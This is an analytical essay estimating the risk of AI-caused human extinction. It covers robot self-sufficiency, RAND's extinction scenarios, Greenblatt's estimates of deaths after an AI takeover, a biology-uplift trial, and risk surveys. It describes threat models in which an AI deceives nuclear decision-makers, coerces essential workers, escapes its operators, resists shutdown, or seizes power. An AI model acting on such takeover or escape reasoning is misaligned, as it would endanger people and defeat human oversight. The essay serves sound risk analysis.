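### The case for slow growth

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that companies are training humanoids on the wrong data. They mostly use video, which doesn't record what the roughly 17,000 touch receptors in a human hand feel. He describes an experiment in which a person took several times longer to pick up and light a match once their fingertips were numbed. Brooks expects robots in practical use to remain far less dexterous than people beyond 2036.

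Binder replies that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks that have no sense of touch. This is a good argument that intelligence can make up for a poor hand, though it assumes a robot as adaptable as the person wearing the hook. In Asterisk, the interviewer Clara Collier raises the possibility that robots could use different sensors from ours, as self-driving cars supplement cameras with lidar. Lee himself thinks cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

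Lee worries more about repairs. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out won't pay for itself, however clever it is. He gives the example of Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that carry lunches along pavements. When he saw them six years earlier, they seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects reliability, maintenance and thin profits.

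The same worry applies to Binder's estimate of how soon a robot would pay for itself. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would recover its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Humanoids already sell for about that price, $29,600 on average according to IDC, but they don't yet perform as well as he assumes. A robot would also save much less if a person had to operate it remotely.

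Lee also stresses workers' unwritten knowledge. He suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants. Cotra thinks companies will train AI on that knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error. Her reply is strongest for chip plants, where the profits are large, and weaker for an obscure valve supplier, which has less reason to pay for automation.

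Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that new technology spreads only as fast as organisations can change. Factories took about 40 years to get most of the benefit of electricity, because they had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. Materials and permits can add delays. The International Energy Agency has estimated that new mines take about 16 years on average from discovery to production. TSMC began building its first advanced chip plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024.

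Cotra doubts that such barriers would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology worked, because AI companies automate eagerly and can buy slower suppliers. Binder similarly argues that if one country banned the robots, another would accept them and get rich. Both arguments seem fair about companies' and governments' willingness to change, but they are less convincing about how long it takes to open a mine.

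### The last few per cent

The two sides also disagree about how much it matters if some tasks are hard to automate. Binder treats it as a minor problem for growth, because if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95% to 99% of a job and employers to keep a person for the rest, because a factory arm plus someone to hand it parts is cheaper than a humanoid robot.

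They could both be right. An economy that was 95% automated could grow enormously and still come to a halt if everybody died, so an industrial explosion wouldn't prove that machines had become self-sufficient. Companies might have little reason to automate the last few jobs if people did them cheaply. An AI aiming to become independent of people would have a reason to, so a programme to automate jobs at a loss would be a warning sign.

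### Whether better software shortens the wait

The two camps' dates for this threshold differ by years because some people expect progress in software to carry over to factories and others don't. The forecasts above with doubling times of 3.5 months and one year start from the same date for superintelligence but end about six years apart. By contrast, an agent that escapes its operators can use computers that already exist.

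Better software would help. If Cotra is right about the bottleneck, one update could make every existing robot more useful overnight. AI could also design simpler robots, plan factories and direct inexperienced human workers. Faster research could therefore make mass production of robots worthwhile sooner, perhaps by many years.

Superintelligence would do less to speed up the building itself. If better planning cut the doubling time from 12 months to nine, ten doublings would take seven and a half years instead of ten. Concrete would still need time to harden. Engineers can speed up wear tests, but can't be sure a joint will last for years without running it for a long time. So if robots have to do the work, self-sufficiency by the end of 2030 looks unlikely even with superintelligence in 2028. It would be much more plausible by the late 2030s.

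Cotra mentions a possible alternative to relying on robots, in which a superintelligence might direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Bacteria show that microscopic things can reproduce quickly from common materials, but nobody has built a machine of this kind that can run an AI or maintain a power station. Lee thinks such technology might take decades to develop. Software progress could speed up this route more than any other, but its timing is also the hardest to predict because there is no production trend to extrapolate.

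Both Cotra and Lee would track the number and quality of humanoid robots that companies make, and Lee would also track their cost and how easy they are to repair. Cotra also wants somebody to map every job in the AI supply chain and track how many people it still needs. She says the difference between a million essential workers and a thousand matters a great deal, because an AI might find a thousand people it could persuade or coerce. Lee thinks an AI could run a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he doubts people would put up with it.

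## Check whether anything could kill every human being

An AI that had taken power, or that no longer needed people, would still have to kill everyone to cause human extinction. About 8.3 billion people live in nearly every climate on Earth, and many of them would notice a catastrophe before it reached them.

### Counting survivors

ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reviews the research on what could end humanity. One definition he cites calls a disaster a global catastrophe if it costs 10 million lives. Another sets the line at a tenth of the world's population, which is now 830 million people. Both are a very long way from extinction:

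| Share of humanity killed | Survivors | Rough comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5 billion | The world in 2017 |
| 60% | 3.3 billion | The world in the mid-1960s |
| 90% | 830 million | The world in the late 18th century |
| 99% | 83 million | Germany |
| 99.99% | 830,000 | A large city |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 | A small town |

Raising the death toll from 99% to 99.99% of humanity means killing another 82 million people, who by then are the hardest to reach.

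RAND's Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a population of a few thousand could eventually revive the species. They would have decent prospects if they all lived on one fertile island, but groups of four scattered over five continents might never meet. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish completed extinction from a state in which people are still alive but can no longer reproduce enough to sustain a population.

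No disaster in recorded history has come close to the lower rows of the table worldwide. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of humanity. Some places escaped, such as American Samoa, which closed its harbours and recorded no deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. The worst case ÓhÉigeartaigh cites is regional. By one estimate, diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed 90% of the indigenous population, whose living descendants still number in the millions.

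Researchers have also used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate the chance of extinction from natural causes, and put it below one in 870,000 per year. That is reassuring about volcanoes and asteroids, but it is little guide to the risk from AI, which, unlike them, could seek out survivors. Modern populations also depend on power and food supplies that their ancestors managed without, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a warning that the estimate doesn't account for this.

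### RAND's search for a scenario

The most direct study of whether AI could kill everyone is RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Vermeer worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

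RAND examined three scenarios. A study like this can refute such a hypothesis with one good counterexample, but it can't confirm it, because someone might always think of a scenario the team missed.

**Nuclear war.** RAND considered governments giving AI a part in nuclear decisions, AI deceiving the people who make those decisions, and AI taking control of weapons without permission. It found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads, but Vermeer says that is too few to target everyone directly or to irradiate all the world's farmland. There would also be less smoke than there was ash from the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Other research supports RAND's conclusion. In one model that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, mostly through famine, but would leave about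 3 billion alive. Another team expects less smoke and a milder outcome.

**Engineered disease.** RAND could not determine whether engineered disease was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length. Vermeer's article is more definite, calling pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, so an AI would then have to find and kill them. It would also need people or capable robots to do physical work, and RAND expected the infrastructure AI runs on to shut down once enough people had died.

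Experts disagree widely about how likely an engineered organism is to cause human extinction. One paper in ÓhÉigeartaigh's review calls the chance extremely low, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts it at one in 30 over the coming century, a figure others have criticised as too high. No comparable event has happened, so neither estimate has much evidence behind it.

RAND found that ordinary climate change, even if AI accelerated it, would leave some places habitable, such as the poles. But much more powerful greenhouse gases exist, some of which last for hundreds or thousands of years, and deliberately releasing enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable quotes RAND calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though RAND added that it was unclear how AI would help bring it about.

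Vermeer says the scheme would take a few hundred million tonnes of gas, produced without international monitors noticing. Hiding that much production would be hard. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere found that someone was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of a banned ozone-destroying gas, and investigators traced much of it to eastern China. If an AI's factories made 300 million tonnes and leaked one part in 10,000, they would release 30,000 tonnes, more than twice that amount.

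RAND also considered combinations of threats. A second threat might kill people who had survived the first, and a small group of survivors would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees that combined shocks are more dangerous than single ones, but he still considers extinction "a very high bar" for several shocks together.

### What an AI would need

From these scenarios RAND derived four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

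1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to control the key physical systems behind the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and hide its actions for long enough to succeed.
4. It would have to carry on without people, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

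Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. The team also thought someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

So the study is less reassuring than some people who cite it suggest. RAND set out to show that no extinction scenario held up, but it could not exclude one scenario, and another might refute its hypothesis. The study does support the conclusions that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about and that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident.

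### Objections to the study

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies and publicises such dangers, objects that nothing would confine a future AI to the three methods RAND chose. This criticism is fair, because new technology could add others. For example, ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that in 2024 leading biologists called for a halt to work on one type of synthetic organism because they feared harm on an unprecedented scale. A commenter on the Observatory's post replied that an AI would still have a limited set of tools, and that a critic ought to name one RAND had overlooked. That is also fair, although it is hard to name a method nobody has thought of yet.

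The Observatory's main argument is that an AI could take control first instead of killing everyone at once. Taking control needs far fewer deaths, and the AI could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The post's example is the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population.

The example shows that conquest can take little force, though the surrender also followed several days of fighting an invading army. The occupation that followed is more relevant to extinction. The occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, which supports the Observatory's claim that control makes mass killing much easier. But most of the Dutch population survived, partly because Germany wanted its labour. Allied armies ended the occupation five years later.

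The killing also depended on human accomplices, who survived it. An AI that ruled through people could order some of them to kill others, but it could not cause extinction that way, because its helpers would remain. To kill them as well, it would need machines or a weapon that worked without human help. The Observatory's argument is therefore strongest for an AI that can safely wait until it has either.

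### Which routes require an AI to outlast people

An AI's dependence on people obstructs some of these routes much more than others.

| Route | What researchers concluded | Must the AI keep running without people? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | RAND found no plausible way to extinction | Not to start the war, but it must to pursue survivors |
| Engineered disease | RAND could not rule it out | Yes, in RAND's account, to reach isolated communities |
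| Deliberate heating | RAND called it a true extinction threat but saw no clear role for AI | No, once the gases are in the air |
| Machine industry spreading over the Earth | Outside RAND's study | Yes, because the machines would replace human workers |

According to RAND's general list, an AI would need to be able to operate without human maintainers in every scenario, but The Sociable's account of the heating scenario omits that requirement. The omission makes sense, because the gases would keep warming the planet long after the last data centre had stopped. The AI would still need people, or machines that could replace them, to build and run the factories beforehand.

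Disease could also continue to spread without its creator. If a pathogen reached every community by itself, the AI would have no survivors to pursue, so it would not matter whether the AI itself survived. RAND's requirement rests on the judgement that some communities would isolate themselves in time. American Samoa's experience supports that judgement, but one success against influenza is limited evidence about a designed disease.

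An AI would also find it easier to keep running without people long enough to find survivors than to become fully self-sufficient. With stored parts and its own power supply, it might last a few years, but a hidden server running on solar panels would have too little computing power for a worldwide search.

### What is known about help with biology

An AI with no plan of its own could also contribute to extinction by helping a person who wanted to cause it. Axios describes two broad paths that worry experts, people weaponising AI and loss of control. Biology gets most of the attention because a lack of knowledge and practical skill has long limited what small groups could do. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which ÓhÉigeartaigh says hoped to wipe out everyone except its own members, tried to make a biological weapon but killed people only with a chemical one.

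*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models give beginners that practical skill. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and divided them at random into two groups. Both groups could use ordinary websites, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The assessors who judged the results did not know which group each person was in.

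The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. With only nine successes in total, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the rate without it, to AI multiplying that rate by 2.6.

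Other results favoured the AI group. Its members did better in four of the five tasks, though not significantly, and a larger share of them completed each of 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The researchers also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Participants in both groups, however, named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with AI found the AI less useful as the weeks passed.

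The trial is good evidence that in mid-2025 a chatbot could not turn most beginners into competent virologists within two months. But the models are now more than a year old, and the results don't show what AI can do for an expert, or for a beginner with more time and a skilled accomplice.

Anthropic's own assessment is more recent and more worrying. In September 2026 it judged that its models had reached the first of its two chemical and biological thresholds, which covers help with known kinds of weapon, but not the second, which covers new kinds. This doesn't contradict the trial, because the models had improved in the meantime. But outsiders can't easily check the judgement, and it describes what the models could do without their safeguards. A member of the public may get much less help.

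Neither piece of evidence is very informative about extinction. A weapon could kill a million people and still leave more than 99.98% of humanity alive. To estimate how much AI raises the risk of extinction, we would need to know how it affects the most capable attackers, and whether any attacker could overcome isolation and the other defences RAND considered. The trial tested neither, and we can't answer either question from a threshold for dangerous help with known weapons.

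### Killing by indifference

RAND's first condition was that an AI must aim at extinction, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think an AI could kill everyone without that aim. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus's (2025) Lawfare review of their book, sets out their reasoning. Training an AI to succeed gives it something like wants, but these may differ greatly from what its developers intended, just as evolution left people with a taste for ice cream. A superintelligence would then pursue its strange purposes as efficiently as it could, and would have little use for people in doing so.

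In their illustrative story, an AI eventually covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. People would die because the machines had taken the land or changed the environment, as a construction crew might destroy an anthill. ÓhÉigeartaigh also describes extinction through indifference, in which an AI changes the environment on a large scale without regard for human survival. RAND found that extinction requires intent, but only in the three scenarios it studied, so its finding does not rebut this argument.

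The argument does need an AI far more powerful than any present system. Kraus accepts that a superintelligence might greatly speed up research, but he doubts that an only moderately superhuman AI could easily invent microscopic, self-copying factories, as the AI in the story does. He also disputes the analogy with evolution, because no engineer was there to stop evolution, inspect the results and make changes. If training partly achieves what developers want, the AI might take power and still place some value on keeping people alive.

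### A small reason to keep people alive

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, uses that possibility to argue that takeover would probably not mean extinction. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half the people then alive would die on average, and the chance of literal extinction would be about 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative.

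He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with total power and no reason to spare people would kill them as its industry expanded. But he thinks sparing them would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Even a very slight preference for human survival could therefore be enough for the AI to spare them.

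Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that some such motive exists, either because the AI cares a little or because others would reward it for keeping people alive. By others he means, among possibilities stranger still, aliens that the AI might one day meet. He then allows a 20% chance that the motive is too weak. The AI might be impatient, or several AIs might be competing too fiercely to spare anything. It might also simply never get round to it, as large organisations often fail to act on their smallest priorities. That gives 0.85 × 0.8, or about a 70% chance that a slight motive would be enough. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he arrives at these guesses:

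| Cause of death | Likely scale | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion of machine industry | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| An AI that actively wants people dead | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | About 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The result depends heavily on Greenblatt's 85% chance that the AI would care at least a little about people. A reader who commented on the notes would put that chance at no more than 10–15%, mainly because an AI with concern for real people seems to require alignment work that had nearly succeeded. With the reader's figure, the chance that a slight motive saves people falls from about 70% to about 10%, and extinction becomes much more likely. Nobody has evidence about a future superintelligence's motives that could settle which figure is better. The argument is firmer in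 claiming that sparing people would take few of the AI's resources, but that won't save anyone if the AI has no preference at all for doing so.

Greenblatt points out that an AI might destroy the biosphere but keep people alive in a shelter. He also counts as dead anyone whom an AI changes without consent into an extremely different person, so some of the people he counts as dead would still be biologically alive.

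People might still pose some threat to an AI in power, which could give it a reason to kill them sooner. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an online discussion, raises the possibility that an AI would want to stop people from building rival AIs. But it could do that by confiscating their chips, and one commenter there puts the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths closer to 50% than to 99%.

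Greenblatt's 25% is the chance of extinction at any point in the 300 years after a takeover, not just soon after one. More than half of it comes from industrial expansion, which could not kill everyone until machines could run without human labour. His definition of takeover also excludes an AI that gains power through deals with people and largely honours those deals, as an AI that still needed workers might do.

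Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people, because they would find it harder to win or keep power without doing so. But an AI that took over early, while it was still fairly weak, would also be the most likely to depend on human workers and allies, which would give it a reason to keep some people alive.

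## Combine the answers into odds by date and decide when action is due

Greenblatt's 25% is the chance of extinction if AI has already taken over. To get from there to the chance of extinction by a particular year, one also has to estimate how likely people are to lose control of AI by then, and how likely that is to end in a takeover:

P(extinction through takeover) = P(loss of control) × P(takeover, given loss of control) × P(extinction, given takeover)

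All three events have to happen before the chosen date. The date matters most for the last factor, because Greenblatt allows 300 years for people to die out after a takeover. If AI took over in 2034, the chance that nobody was left by 2036 would usually be much lower than the chance that nobody was left after 300 years.

The formula covers only extinction that follows a takeover. The chance of extinction through human misuse, or through an AI that never held power, is a separate number to add at the end. Misuse is easy to count twice, because a quoted p(doom) (probability of doom) may already include it.

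### A worried reader and a sceptical one

The inputs in this table are invented, to show how the formula behaves.

| Reader and deadline | Loss of control | Takeover, given that | Extinction, given that | Extinction through takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, end of 2027 | 30% | 5% | 2% | 0.03% |
| Worried, end of 2036 | 60% | 50% | 35% | 10.5% |
| Sceptical, end of 2036 | 30% | 2% | 5% | 0.03% |

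The sceptic's figure for 2027 can't be higher than the one for the whole decade, so both readers put the chance of extinction by the end of 2027 at no more than 3 in 10,000. By 2036 their estimates differ by a factor of 350. They might not notice that they agree about 2027 if they argue about whether AI is about to kill everyone without giving dates.

The 350-fold gap between the sceptic and the worried reader is the product of three smaller disagreements: a factor of 2 on loss of control, 25 on takeover and 7 on extinction. News of escaped agents bears mainly on the first. Even if it convinced the sceptic that loss of control was certain, the sceptic's estimate of the chance of extinction would rise only from 0.03% to 0.1%. If the sceptic instead accepted the worried reader's 50% for takeover, the estimate would rise to 0.75%. Evidence that an escaped agent can keep power should therefore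 raise the sceptic's estimate much more than another break-in would.

The worried reader's numbers rise steeply because this reader expects agents to become reliable and robots useful within the decade. The 35% is still hard to defend. It is higher than Greenblatt's 25%, even though it allows only a few years where Greenblatt allows 300, and machines will probably still need people for much of that time. Using 25% instead lowers the worried reader's total to 7.5%, which is 250 times the sceptic's. The sceptic's 2% also needs defending, because it assumes agents will stay too brittle to hold power, and on the fastest trend much of that brittleness could be gone by 2029.

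Changing the definition of loss of control shouldn't change the overall probability. Under a loose definition, the July attack on Hugging Face already counts, so the first factor is 100%. The worried reader then has to cut the second factor from 50% to 30% to keep the overall probability the same. Anyone who raises the first factor because of the attack but leaves the second alone has raised their forecast only because the definition changed.

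Suppose both readers put extinction through misuse of AI at 0.1% by 2036, another invented figure. The worried reader's total rises only from 10.5% to 10.6%, but the sceptic's rises from 0.03% to 0.13%, and misuse makes up over three-quarters of it. So a person who thinks an AI takeover is far-fetched may still have good reason to worry about AI and biology.

### Whether a long chain of steps makes extinction unlikely

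Pinker's complaint about "one dubious assumption after another" can be put as arithmetic. If extinction requires six independent events, each with a 50% chance, the chance of all six is under 2%.

The forecaster Nate Silver used this reasoning in August 2015 to estimate Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages, gave Trump about a 50% chance at each and multiplied these to get 2%. Trump won the nomination, which by itself proves little about a 2% forecast, but the method had an obvious fault. A candidate who survived the first five stages would probably be much stronger than Silver assumed, and so would have a better than even chance at the sixth.

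Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People find that hard. They tend to judge how likely each step is from the world as it is now, which can make the total much too low if the steps share a cause.

Rapid progress in AI could be such a cause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance of fast progress by 2036 and a 70% chance of slow progress:

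| Progress | Loss of control | Takeover, given that | Extinction, given that | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (30% likely) | 90% | 60% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Slow (70% likely) | 20% | 1% | 5% | 0.01% |

The overall chance of extinction is 0.3 × 21.6% + 0.7 × 0.01%, or about 6.5%. Averaging each column first gives 41%, 19% and 16%, which multiply to only 1.2%. That figure is too low because a takeover would be strong evidence of fast progress. In this example, the chance of takeover once AI has escaped control and the chance of extinction after a takeover are both about 40%, rather than the averages of 19% and 16%.

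Grossi (2025) makes a related argument about models in which AI causes a catastrophe only if several layers of protection all fail. He argues that, for someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another, the structural relations between the layers make catastrophe more probable than it first seems. He also thinks any such estimate is uncertain because we can't be sure which outcomes are possible, and multiplying the probabilities more carefully can't remove that uncertainty.

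One step can also make another less likely. An early takeover would be more likely to leave people alive, because the AI would still need workers, and a frightening loss of control could lead governments to impose restrictions that make takeover less likely. The reply to Pinker is right that a long list of steps doesn't by itself make the conclusion improbable, but it doesn't show that the overall probability is high.

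Bates points out in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that when each probability could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, a few very dangerous possibilities can dominate the average. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, and he thought it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%. The two-row example works the same way. The average risk is 6.5%, but we are probably safe, because there is a 70% chance that we are in the row where the risk is 0.01%. An insurer would care about the average, and a government would benefit a great deal from finding out early which row it is in.

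### What surveys and forecasting studies found

In the autumn of 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers, which 2,778 people answered. Different respondents got differently worded questions about disaster. One group's median answer was a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another group's median was a 10% chance that the same outcome would happen because humans could not control advanced AI.

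The second question describes one way the first outcome could happen, so what it describes can't be twice as likely. Presumably the mention of losing control made the danger easier to imagine. Neither question had a deadline, and both counted outcomes in which people are disempowered but survive. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, that the median view was something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", which is a narrower event than the one the researchers had estimated. Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer.

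The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used more precise questions and defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Participants debated in teams and tried to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

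The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its participants underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters more than the AI experts. The superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9%, but AI did reach it. That is a reason to distrust their sense of timing, but a weaker reason to distrust their judgment of whether a capable AI would kill people.

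The wording of such questions can greatly change the answers, and hardly anyone who says "1%" has considered whether they mean one in a million. A reader commenting on the same announcement pointed to a passage on the general public in the tournament's report. People's estimates of the chance of extinction were six orders of magnitude lower when researchers asked for odds, such as one in so many, instead of a percentage.

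In the spring of 2023, the same institute brought 22 people together for about two months to find out why they disagreed. The 11 worried participants were experts on AI, and most of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Neither group moved far towards the other. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover.

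They also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point. The sceptics said real demonstrations would change their minds more than theory would. The British tests of self-replication and the attack on Hugging Face have since provided some of that evidence, though no AI has yet kept itself running against a determined attempt to shut it down.

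The two groups' forecasts were much closer over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery in that time. So much of their disagreement about this century was about how soon things could go wrong.

The newest figures come from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that uses AI systems as forecasters. Its organisers include Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who made superforecasting famous. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that these systems put the chance that AI will kill about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. They also forecast disasters as small as a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage, which Harford considers an advantage because people can check those forecasts against events. *The AI Superforecasters Are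 Here*, from Astral Codex Ten, reports that ordinary AI models in May 2026 were getting close to the combined forecast of users of Metaculus, a prediction website, but were still far behind its best professionals. Neither people nor AI systems have a record of forecasting disasters that kill a billion people.

| Study and date | Event | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, autumn 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | 5% |
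| The same survey, other respondents | The same, because people cannot control AI | None | 10% |
| Persuasion tournament, June–October 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| Collaboration of opponents, spring 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent collapse | 2100 | Worried 20%, sceptical 0.12% |
| Automatic AI Risks Outlook, September 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | 2030 and 2050 | Under 0.5% and under 5% |

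None of these studies asked about extinction by 2036, so none of them can tell the two invented readers who is right.

### The objection that nobody knows enough to give a number

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all of these figures. They first made this argument in July 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and published it again in September 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*.

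Narayanan and Kapoor first consider how people justify a risk estimate. An insurer uses records of similar drivers, but there are no records of species that built a superintelligence. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids because they understand the physics and have counted thousands of small impacts. We have no comparable theory for predicting how AI and governments will behave, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons the tournament's forecasters had given and found the same speculations anyone might offer. In their view, the forecasters "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than other people's.

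Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on elections is very little evidence of how well they can forecast events with a chance of one in a million. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answered separate sets of questions, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better under the logarithmic scoring rule, and a trillion under another common rule. The example is somewhat unfair, since rivals in a tournament normally answer the same questions. By a rough calculation, about 100,000 shared questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. But no tournament has close to that many questions, so their conclusion still holds.

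They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic scoring rule also discourages estimates near zero, because the penalty is unlimited for giving zero to something that then happens and tiny for giving 1% to something that never does. But other groups could attract people who give lower estimates, and the tournament's forecasters underestimated AI's progress.

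The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports a similar view from the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz. She compares a 30.5% estimate by nine forecasters with the superforecasters' 0.38% and concludes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". The estimates differ partly because the 30.5% was for a catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200, and the 0.38% was for extinction by 2100. But even among people who answered the same tournament question, a quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a number too small to see on the graph.

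The academic literature does not help much. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers about existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little to back them, including speculative calculations of tipping points.

The objection is convincing about the totals. A government that closed a laboratory because of a 10% estimate from someone on the internet could not give a judge a good explanation of where the figure came from. The objection is less convincing as a reason to do nothing, because a government that takes no precautions is also guessing, in its case that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises one of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panels.

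Splitting the total into factors meets some of the objection, because people can observe things that bear on the factors, such as how long an agent runs after someone orders it to stop or how many workers a chip plant needs. They can't observe a 10.5% chance of extinction. Harford gives an example of what a single figure can hide. A large mainframe maker once forecast world demand for computing power with great care but forgot to ask whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops.

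### When to start

Extinction is the wrong event to count back from. By definition, people can't reverse an AI takeover, so a safeguard that arrives after one is useless even if everybody is still alive. The latest sensible starting date is therefore:

start = date of the first irreversible event − time needed to build the safeguard

The first irreversible event could come before a takeover, if rogue software spread too widely for anyone to remove or someone released a pathogen. If people lose influence gradually, there may be no particular day to count back from. A practical deadline in that case is the point at which hospitals and governments can no longer work without AI.

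Nobody knows the date of the first irreversible event, so a planner has to decide how much risk of being late is acceptable. In the two invented readers' table, multiplying the first two factors gives each reader's estimate of the chance of a takeover. The worried reader's estimate is 1.5% by the end of 2027 and 30% by 2036, and the sceptic's is 0.6% by 2036. Suppose both want a safeguard in place before the chance passes 1%. The worried reader's estimate passes 1% during 2027, so work on any safeguard that takes more than a year should already have begun. The sceptic's is still below 1% in 2036, so a five-year project could wait until at least 2031. They disagree about when to start even though both think extinction almost certainly won't happen next year.

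A company can build some safeguards within weeks, such as an automatic stop for its training runs, but it should also allow time for tests, since OpenAI's automatic stop reportedly failed in September. Laws take longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, before most of its duties applied. The time needed for treaties varies widely. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, and it took effect in 1989. The Chemical Weapons Convention took over a decade to negotiate and another four years to enter into force.

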